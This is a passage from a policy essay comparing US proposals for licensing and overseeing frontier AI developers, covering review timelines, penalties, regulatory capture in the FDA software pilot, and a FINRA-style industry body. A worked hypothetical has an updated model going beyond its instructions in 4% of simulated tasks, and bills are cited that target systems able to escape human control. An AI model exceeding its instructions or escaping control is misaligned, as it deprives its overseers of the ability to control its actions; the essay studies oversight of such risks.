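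The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is one of the stricter proposals. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would ban systems that could escape human control, require government authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, and require approval of each model before deployment.

| Proposal | Who or what needs permission | Who tests | How officials can stop a model |
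|---|---|---|---|
| Jayapal's charter framework | The company and each high-risk system | A federal facility; officials and certified nonprofits after release | Direct order from inspectors |
| MONITOR Act | Each advanced model | Independent verification organizations | Refuse the licence |
| SAFE AI Act draft | No licence, but models must meet federal standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary blocks it |
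| FRONTIER Act | None | Independent verification organizations | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's October draft | None | Outside evaluators registered with Commerce | A judge's order, at Commerce's request |
| Sanders–Casar bill | The company's work on advanced models, and each such model | A new federal department | Order to disconnect, modify or disable it |
| California's recommendations | No licence, but developers must meet state standards | Licensed independent verification organizations | Immediate state order, with court review afterwards |

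Two of these proposals require company-level permission, and both also require approval of models. None of the seven offers the exchange the FDA tried.

### One update under three schemes

In a hypothetical case, a developer uses more reinforcement learning to extend the time that a model it already sells can work on its own from two hours to two days. After training, the company tests the update for 30 days. The update is no better than the old version at helping with weapons, but it goes beyond its instructions in 4% of simulated tasks, compared with 1% for the old version. The company's safety framework allows up to 5%.

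Under a company licence, the developer decides whether to release the update. It has run the tests and followed its framework, as the licence requires, so it releases the update on day 30. The regulator sees the 4% figure at its next quarterly examination, on about day 75. It may think the developer's limit was too generous and order a change, but by then customers have used the update for 45 days.

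Under a model licence, someone first has to decide whether the update counts as a new model. If it does, the company applies on day 30 with its test results. Outside testers repeat the tests and add some of their own, and the agency decides 90 days later, on day 120. Customers keep the old version until then. The agency could refuse the update, or approve it provided the update works alone for no more than eight hours at a time. But unless the law also covers internal use, the company can spend those 90 days using the update to write code for its successor, work in which a model that exceeds its instructions could do a lot of damage.

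A mixed scheme would license the company, examine it regularly and keep evaluators on site. The regulator would agree limits with the company in advance, much as the FDA now does with change plans for medical devices. An update within the limits could go out as soon as the company gave notice. In this example, the regulator has set the limit for going beyond instructions at 2%. The evaluators see the 4% result on day 20, when the company does. Because the result is over the limit, the update goes to a review that covers only this behaviour. Reviewers don't have to recheck the company's security, which inspectors checked in the spring, and they can rely on the weapons tests that the evaluators watched. The agency decides on day 60.

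| | Company licence | Model licence | Mixed scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the release | The company | The agency | The company within the agreed limits, otherwise the agency |
| Day of the decision | 30 | 120 | 60 (30 if within the limits) |
| Main evidence | The company's own tests | The company's tests and outside tests of the model | The company's tests, which evaluators watch, and outside tests of the problem |
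| Day the regulator learns of the 4% result | About 75 | 30 | 20 |

The ranking changes if the update only repairs a weakness that lets users bypass the safeguards. A company licence and the mixed scheme both let the developer install the repair the same day, though the mixed scheme requires a notice to the regulator. A model licence would leave customers with the weaker version for three months unless the law exempted urgent repairs. The FDA raised the same concern about medical software, writing that swift security updates can reduce the risk from a device. If the law did exempt repairs, a company could try to describe a larger change as one, so somebody would have to check what each update changed.

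The mixed scheme does best in this example partly because the regulator happened to have a limit on the right behaviour. If the update had developed a new skill that no limit covered, it could have gone out on day 30. The evaluators would need the power to refer any update for review, even one within every limit. The scheme also needs the most staff, because officials have to both examine companies and test models.

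### How long can a review take?

The 90 days in the example are an assumption, but not an extreme one, since the FDA usually aims to decide on a 510(k) notice within 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. Ninety days is also longer than a model usually stays in the lead.

The agency's workload would be a bigger problem. Suppose five developers each submit an update every six weeks. That makes about 43 applications a year. The average number under review is the number of applications per year multiplied by the length of a review in years:

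43 × (90 ÷ 365) ≈ 11

About 11 reviews would therefore be open at any time, and each developer would have two more updates ready before it got an answer on the first. With 30-day reviews, the agency would have between three and four open. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) says that a release requirement run by CAISI would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It counts about five frontier laboratories and suggests that, at that scale, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry that has to start from nothing.

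Legislators would also have to decide what happens when the agency misses its deadline. If the model can be released anyway, an overworked agency will in effect approve models it hasn't finished checking. If the model has to wait, a government that wanted to stop AI development could do so by not hiring reviewers. Companies would fight hard over this rule, which could matter more than the length of the deadline.

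A long review could also help foreign competitors. A September report from Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware, put the leading closed American models just over four months ahead of open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. A 90-day wait would use up most of that lead. But the review need not add a full 90 days, because officials can start testing when training ends, while the company runs its own tests. Companies have also shown they can accept some delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

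Amodei's outline includes a possible 60- to 90-day wait before a company can use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Customers could use the model in the meantime, so the public would lose less than if the release were delayed. The rule would apply to internal work that release licences don't cover. To enforce it, a government would also need the embedded evaluators, because only someone inside the company could see what its engineers were using the model for.

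### Taking a licence away

A company will take licensing seriously only if it believes it could lose its licence. If thousands of hospitals, banks and government offices used one developer's models, revoking its licence overnight would harm them as well as the developer. The developer and the regulator would both know this, so the threat of revocation would be less credible.

The closest test has been the June letter to Anthropic, which showed that the government is willing to disrupt a leading company. But the restrictions lasted only 18 days and didn't affect Anthropic's other models, and nobody has tried to shut down a whole developer.

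Companies' long-term contracts make revoking a licence harder every year. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and can't cancel about 80% of it, according to the Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. The article argues that such commitments give a company a strong incentive against any pause, even one that its own safety researchers recommend. They would also give its lenders, suppliers and shareholders a reason to lobby against revocation. If the payments were spread evenly, the part Anthropic can't cancel would come to about $41 billion a year, whether or not it had a licence.

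In theory, even a small chance of losing its licence should deter a company from breaking the rules. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could make $200 million by skipping a test and releasing a model early. If losing its licence would wipe out all of that value, a 1 in 5,000 chance of revocation would cancel out the gain. But the executives may be sure that no official would close the company over one skipped test. In that case the threat won't deter them, however large the loss would be, and a smaller penalty that they expect to pay would work better.

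Fines are the simplest smaller penalty. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The lower fine is less than 2% of the $113 million a day that Anthropic would owe for computing, and the higher fine is about 18%. A company might pay the lower fine for a few weeks to stay ahead of a rival. A fine set as a share of revenue, as in Europe, would increase as the company grew.

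Legislators can also punish the people responsible without affecting customers. The Sanders–Casar bill would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for certain decision-makers who recklessly violate it. Jayapal's framework includes a milder penalty, perjury charges for false safety certifications. Personal penalties might make executives more careful about what they sign, but they might also make staff less willing to put problems in writing.

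Other sanctions restrict what the company does next. A regulator could let a developer keep running its existing models but bar it from releasing new ones, training larger ones or using its best model for research. Customers such as hospitals would keep their services, though the developer's models would gradually fall behind competitors'. This kind of sanction suits a company-level failure such as poor security, where stopping one model would leave the others just as exposed. If the fault is in one model, an order against that model is enough, and customers can often go back to the previous version.

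If a company had to close, officials would need someone to keep its models running for a while. When an American bank fails, regulators usually find another bank to take over the accounts, often within a weekend, or run the failed bank themselves until they can sell it. An AI law could similarly let officials appoint a caretaker, perhaps a cloud company that already hosts the models. Without the developer's research staff, the caretaker could still answer customers' requests but would struggle to fix new weaknesses in the safeguards, so the arrangement could only be temporary.

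The mixed scheme provides the most credible threat. A company that broke the rules could lose its right to release routine updates without a review, and would have to submit each one to the agency until it earned the right back. Because customers would keep everything they already had, officials could impose this penalty after a moderate violation without worrying about who depended on the company. A developer that releases an update every six weeks would be affected almost immediately. The threat would weaken, though, if the agency made its ordinary reviews so quick that they caused little delay.

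## Would the companies end up shaping their own regulation?

A scheme that mixes company licences with model reviews needs officials to agree on limits with each developer, work in its offices and rely on some of its tests. This makes the officials better informed, but it also gives the company many chances to influence them. This can lead to regulatory capture, where regulation comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Capture can happen without bribery, because an official who hears about a problem only from the company's engineers may come to see it as they do.

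Companies can gain this influence by several routes:

- They help to write the standards.
- They know more than the regulator, so officials depend on them for facts.
- They choose and pay the auditors who check them.
- Their staff take jobs at the regulator, and officials take jobs with them.
- They support rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

Regulators have to talk to an industry to write good rules for it, so a channel for company influence doesn't by itself prove capture. Proving capture would require showing that the companies' influence made the rules weaker, or more favorable to particular firms, than they would otherwise have been. The channels in the FDA pilot are well documented, but there is very little evidence about their effects.

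### The nine companies in the FDA pilot

In September 2017 the FDA chose Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported 103 applicants. The FDA said it had considered each company's size, record of quality, clinical field and product risk, and it picked start-ups as well as large firms. It didn't explain in its announcement how it weighed these factors.

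The nine companies then helped design a scheme for judging companies like themselves. Under the FDA's *Software Precertification Program Model*, each company would collect measures of its own "culture of quality". The FDA and the companies would combine the measures and update the framework together, though the FDA alone would decide who earned certification. *Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health Pre-Cert Program* (Mezher, 2018) describes how FDA staff spent two days at each company to identify its traits and practices. Bakul Patel, the FDA's associate director for digital health, said at the start that he expected to learn "how the industry defines organizational excellence". He later regretted calling the program a pilot and, according to RAPS (2018), thought it was better described as a development program that the FDA, digital health experts and other stakeholders had created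 together.

The FDA confirmed in its final report that its early appraisals served mainly to help it choose later criteria. Companies can shape criteria through such appraisals without trying to. For example, if all nine companies recorded how fast they fix defects but none recorded how often doctors overrule the software, officials who built their list of criteria from site visits would find the first measure quickly and might never think of the second.

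The FDA also sought input from beyond the nine companies, urging everyone else to act as a "10th participant". Outsiders responded, but Mulero (2018), in *CDRH Faces Tight Deadline as Questions Raised on Pre-Cert Pilot Design*, found that their feedback kept raising more questions than it answered.

The FDA also recruited people with industry experience to work part-time for six months on the design, according to Medtech Insight's *US FDA*, and put these "entrepreneurs in residence" on the team that ran the pilot. This was a sensible way to get expertise the FDA lacked, but it would have created a conflict of interest if any of them planned to return to a company that wanted certification. The FDA didn't say in its plan where they came from.

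FDA staff did the appraisals, so no company chose or paid its own appraiser. But the companies had some control over the evidence. Health Data Management's *Senators voice concerns with FDA software precertification program* reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith objected that the FDA did not intend to collect the raw data behind the companies' figures. A company could therefore have decided which complaints to count before the FDA saw its complaint rate.

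The best-documented move between regulator and industry is Patel's. In May 2022, four months before the final report, he left the FDA for a senior job on digital health strategy and regulation at Google (Hammerand, 2022, *Google Health hires FDA's chief digital health officer*). Google confirmed the hire, according to MedTech Dive. Google had bought Fitbit the year before, and its parent company owned Verily, so Patel joined a group that included two of the pilot's nine participants. There is no evidence that the prospect of this job affected his decisions at the FDA, and the agency ended the pilot soon after he left.

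### What the critics objected to

The three senators mainly objected to secrecy. *FDA's Special Treatment Of Big Tech Faces Mounting Scrutiny* (Stawicki, 2019) reports that the FDA answered a 2018 letter with 19 pages, and the senators replied with 10 pages of further questions. They still couldn't tell what evidence the FDA used to decide that a company met the agency's principles. The secrecy was partly excusable because some of what the companies provided was confidential commercial information that the FDA couldn't lawfully publish. Even so, outsiders couldn't check whether the companies had shown the FDA a fair sample.

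Diana Zuckerman, who runs the National Center for Health Research, thought that any subjective test of a company would produce low standards. She pointed out that prestigious companies have often hidden the risks of their products. A vice president at Amgen, a large biotechnology company outside the pilot, told the FDA that the proposed appraisal didn't make clear how a company could show that it consistently produced good clinical evidence.

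Medtech Insight's *One Small Step For US FDA, But Maybe A Giant Leap* mentions a critic who asked whether the FDA's certification program gave certain companies unfair advantages. The early design gives this worry some support, because the FDA envisioned two levels of certification and suggested reserving the higher one for companies with experience in health care. Experience is relevant to patient safety, but the rule would also have limited every newcomer to the lower level, however good its software was.

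These objections describe risks. The FDA's final report contains no finding that the participants distorted the criteria, and no critic cited a case in which a participant got a weaker review. Every product in the pilot went through the normal process, and the agency never set a passing score, so the companies had no finished standard to distort. The pilot ended too early to show whether capture would have followed.

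The FDA then passed further development to the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a partnership between the agency and industry. Bradley Thompson's law firm, Epstein Becker Green, says he had the opposite worry to capture by industry, which was that the consortium would copy the FDA's priorities and overlook other questions of public policy.

### Developers writing AI rules

The FDA could choose from more than a hundred companies, while an AI regulator would face about five frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that these developers hold the models, the testing methods and most of the skilled people that evaluation requires. The Obernolte–Trahan discussion draft implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) estimates that engineers of the necessary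 quality cost about $1 million a year each. Fifty of them would use up half of CAISI's budget, before secure computing and other expenses.

Developers also propose legislation. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026. The law would build on those of California, New York and Illinois, and override state laws on the same risks. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. CAISI would also work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.

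The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this last provision would give companies more lasting influence than the wording of the statute, because whoever defines the measure decides what counts as dangerous. For example, a laboratory where AI writes most of the code but people still choose the experiments might score close to zero on the share of research projects that AI completes alone. The same laboratory might already have doubled its speed if the measure is how much faster it gets results. A company that wanted fewer controls would prefer to be measured by the share of projects, and it could make a reasonable technical case for that.

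OpenAI defends these choices by saying that democratic governments must make the rules and that several sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper. It wants deadlines so that companies can keep improving models in small steps, and it would add to CAISI's duties gradually as the agency gains staff. The institute agrees that some industry input is unavoidable and that it is legitimate to avoid a single government censor. But the terms together favour OpenAI, because the developer makes the final decision on every release and an underfunded CAISI would cause it no delay.

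The institute also warns that Congress could override state laws before the federal system works. OpenAI asks for the override only once a comprehensive framework is "in place", but the framework's mandatory evaluations would start only when CAISI was ready. Congress could therefore regard the framework as in place, and override the states, years before anyone had to evaluate a model.

In 2026, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a framework modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests. The draft bill it circulated privately that autumn was weaker on this point, because officials would first have had to persuade a judge. This is a good reason to be suspicious of company drafts. Anthropic backed down after the draft leaked, which is evidence that publicity works.

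### Companies rewriting their own promises

State laws rely on safety frameworks that the developers write, so it matters how well companies follow their own rules. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years, but names no specific cases.

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a new version that added regular risk reports and published safety plans. But under the new version, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

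One serious argument for the change is that if one company stops while equally capable rivals continue, dangerous models still arrive at about the same time, and the more careful company loses its influence over them. Anthropic also later delayed pretraining, which shows that it can still slow down. But if all five developers reasoned this way, each would wait for the others and none would stop. A rule that bound all of them would solve this problem, unlike a framework that each company can rewrite. The argument for weakening the promise therefore also supports standards that the companies don't control.

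### Competition

Regulation can protect large companies by making life harder for small ones. In the invented example from the discussion of thresholds, an established developer spends $15 billion a year on AI and a laboratory spends $1.5 billion. If each had compliance costs of $30 million a year, that would be 0.2% of the developer's budget and 2% of the laboratory's. Neither company would close over that, but a 90-day wait for permission would be more serious. The developer would keep earning money from its other products, while the laboratory, which earns almost nothing, would spend about $370 million during the wait.

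Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a high threshold to protect smaller companies. Ball (2025) worries in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold for models would eventually cover smaller firms that might be unable to comply. Thomas would cover start-ups that train frontier models, because companies covered by his scheme can vote on its rules. He thinks the cost of taking part is tiny compared with the cost of frontier computing. He is probably right about companies that have already paid for a training run of 10^26 operations. His argument doesn't apply to a company still raising that money, since investors will also consider the cost and delay of regulation.

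The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about OpenAI's blueprint. OpenAI says it wants to avoid locking today's industry structure into law, but the blueprint's audits and evaluations could still add costs for start-ups entering the frontier tier. The effect depends on the threshold and on who pays, and OpenAI specifies neither.

A company licence could also harm competition. In the mixed scheme, a developer with a good inspection record can release routine updates after giving notice. If a newcomer needs several years of inspections to earn the same right, established companies will be able to update their models much faster. A law could reduce this advantage by giving newcomers the right after one successful inspection. This would sacrifice little, because a few years of good inspections don't prove much.

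### Product review can be captured too

Supporters of company-level rules can reply that reviewing each product does not prevent capture. The Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs one at a time, but it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An agency that approved AI models one by one would have the same difficulty, because it would need tests and the developers know the most about designing them.

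The reply is right, but outsiders can check a regulator's decision about a product more easily than its appraisal of a company. When a model is on the market, researchers at a university or a foreign institute can run their own tests and publish the results. They can't inspect a company's security or read the minutes of its safety meetings. If a captured regulator gave a company a good appraisal, the only people able to contradict it might be the company's own employees. Company-level rules therefore need stronger protections against capture, especially ones that involve people whom neither the company nor the regulator controls.

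### Ways to limit capture

Most of the proposed remedies already exist in other industries, but few have applied to frontier AI developers.

| Remedy | Where it already operates | Use in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria with public comment | Most US federal rulemaking | Partly, in the EU's Code of Practice |
| Auditors whom the company doesn't choose | A trial of pollution audits in India | None |
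| Licensed private verifiers | Security assessments of cloud services for the US government | Proposed |
| Government evaluators | Bank and nuclear supervision | Voluntary, in the UK and US |
| Whistleblower protection | US securities law | California, since January 2026 |
| Several enforcers | Brokers answer to federal, state and industry bodies | State laws, with federal bills that might override them |
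| Supervised industry body | Securities, futures, the power grid, horse racing | Proposed |

Published criteria let outsiders see when a standard gets weaker. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that developers contribute to CAISI's methods, but that CAISI publish them, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say. Changes to binding rules would normally go through public comment, even though this takes time, and the agency would have to justify them. The institute also wants companies to give the regulator complete copies of their safety reports, because otherwise a developer can hide an awkward result by calling it a trade secret.

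Illinois will let developers choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to write favorable reports so that they are hired again. A stricter law could remove that incentive by having the regulator pick the auditor and pay it from a fund to which all developers contribute.

The best evidence for assigning auditors independently comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. In a randomized trial, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. Those auditors reported pollution more accurately, and the factories cut their emissions. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved on its own. Pollution is also easier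 to recheck than a company's safety culture. And there are few qualified auditors of frontier AI, so the same few would repeatedly audit the same few companies.

Ball proposes that government license several private verification bodies. Developers could choose to have one of them certify that they met a heightened standard of care, and in return would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, similarly paired private certification with a legal defence.

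Ball thinks competition between private verifiers would help to discover good methods. A developer that can choose its verifier will be tempted to choose the most lenient, and Ball includes safeguards against this "race to the bottom". ARI would have government do the checking first, because no private market for it exists yet, and hand over work only as approved private bodies prove themselves. Government would keep the power to act if those bodies failed.

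**Government evaluators** don't depend on the developer for their next contract. The UK AI Security Institute's results on GPT-6 Astra were much less flattering than OpenAI's own tests, which suggests that a public body can publish things a developer wouldn't. But evaluators need to hire people who have worked at frontier laboratories, many of whom will want to go back. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's blueprint encourages temporary government service without proposing limits on conflicts of interest. The usual limits are to keep former employees away from decisions about their old company and make officials wait before joining a company they regulated. A long wait might discourage good engineers from joining the government.

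Whistleblowers can contradict both a company and a friendly regulator if the law lets them report to someone else. American securities law offers tested models. An AI law would also have to define its terms. OpenAI's proposal would protect reports about "severe risks" without defining them, so an employee couldn't know in advance whether the law covered her.

Having several enforcers makes capture harder because a company has to influence all of them. If a federal agency ignored a broken promise, a state attorney general could still sue. Companies object that they would face conflicting rules in different states. Congress could resolve much of this problem by setting one federal standard and letting states enforce it too. ARI would have Congress override state rules only on the exact subject it chose to regulate, and only if the federal framework was strong.

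### A FINRA for frontier AI

The most ambitious proposal would let the industry write rules but control how it does so. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that makes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026. Google published its own proposal in June, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for such a body in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for one that would report to the SEC.

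In Thomas's design, every developer with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations would have to join the regulatory organization. Technical staff would draft the rules, and separate enforcement staff would audit the companies and test their models, including those used only internally. A federal supervisor would approve each rule. It could also demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. This gives the companies a reason to act, since they would rather write the rule themselves. A developer that disputed a finding could appeal to the board, then the supervisor, then a federal court.

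The board is the main protection against capture. FINRA's has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas also wants a majority of independent members. The developers would elect the industry governors, so that no company had a guaranteed seat. But because he wants governors whom the industry respects, he would seat a new independent governor only with the support of majorities of both the industry and the independent governors. With five industry governors, any three could block a candidate they thought too strict. The supervisor could veto candidates but couldn't appoint its own. It would be safer to let the supervisor fill a seat after the industry had rejected two or three qualified people.

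The small number of developers weakens the comparison with FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms, so a few of them can't easily control it. Developers might want strict scrutiny of their rivals, as Thomas expects, but five companies that all expect to be examined could instead go easy on one another. He would let the supervisor enforce the rules directly, which helps if the supervisor has enough expertise to notice such leniency. He would also fund the body through a charge on computing providers so that it didn't depend on any one developer. This would only partly separate it from developers, because Google and Amazon both provide computing and develop models.

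FINRA's record is inconclusive. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his fraud, but the SEC missed it too. These failures are a reason to want more than one competent examiner, whether or not one is an industry body.

Thomas's best argument is that a private body would be better protected from political control. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a government regulator may change direction with each administration. The private body's board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. After the Commerce Department's sudden restrictions on Anthropic in June, developers have good reason to value this protection. But it would not stop the companies from gaining control of the body, so it makes the rules for choosing the board even more important.

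The full plan would need an act of Congress. Until then, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilizing industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. They could draft testing guidelines for CAISI's approval, and the government could buy only from companies that followed them. He says one incentive for joining early would be an advantage in setting norms that would probably last. That advantage is the plan's main defect for anyone worried about capture. Congress could reduce the damage by making the early guidelines expire unless a board with an independent majority approved them again.
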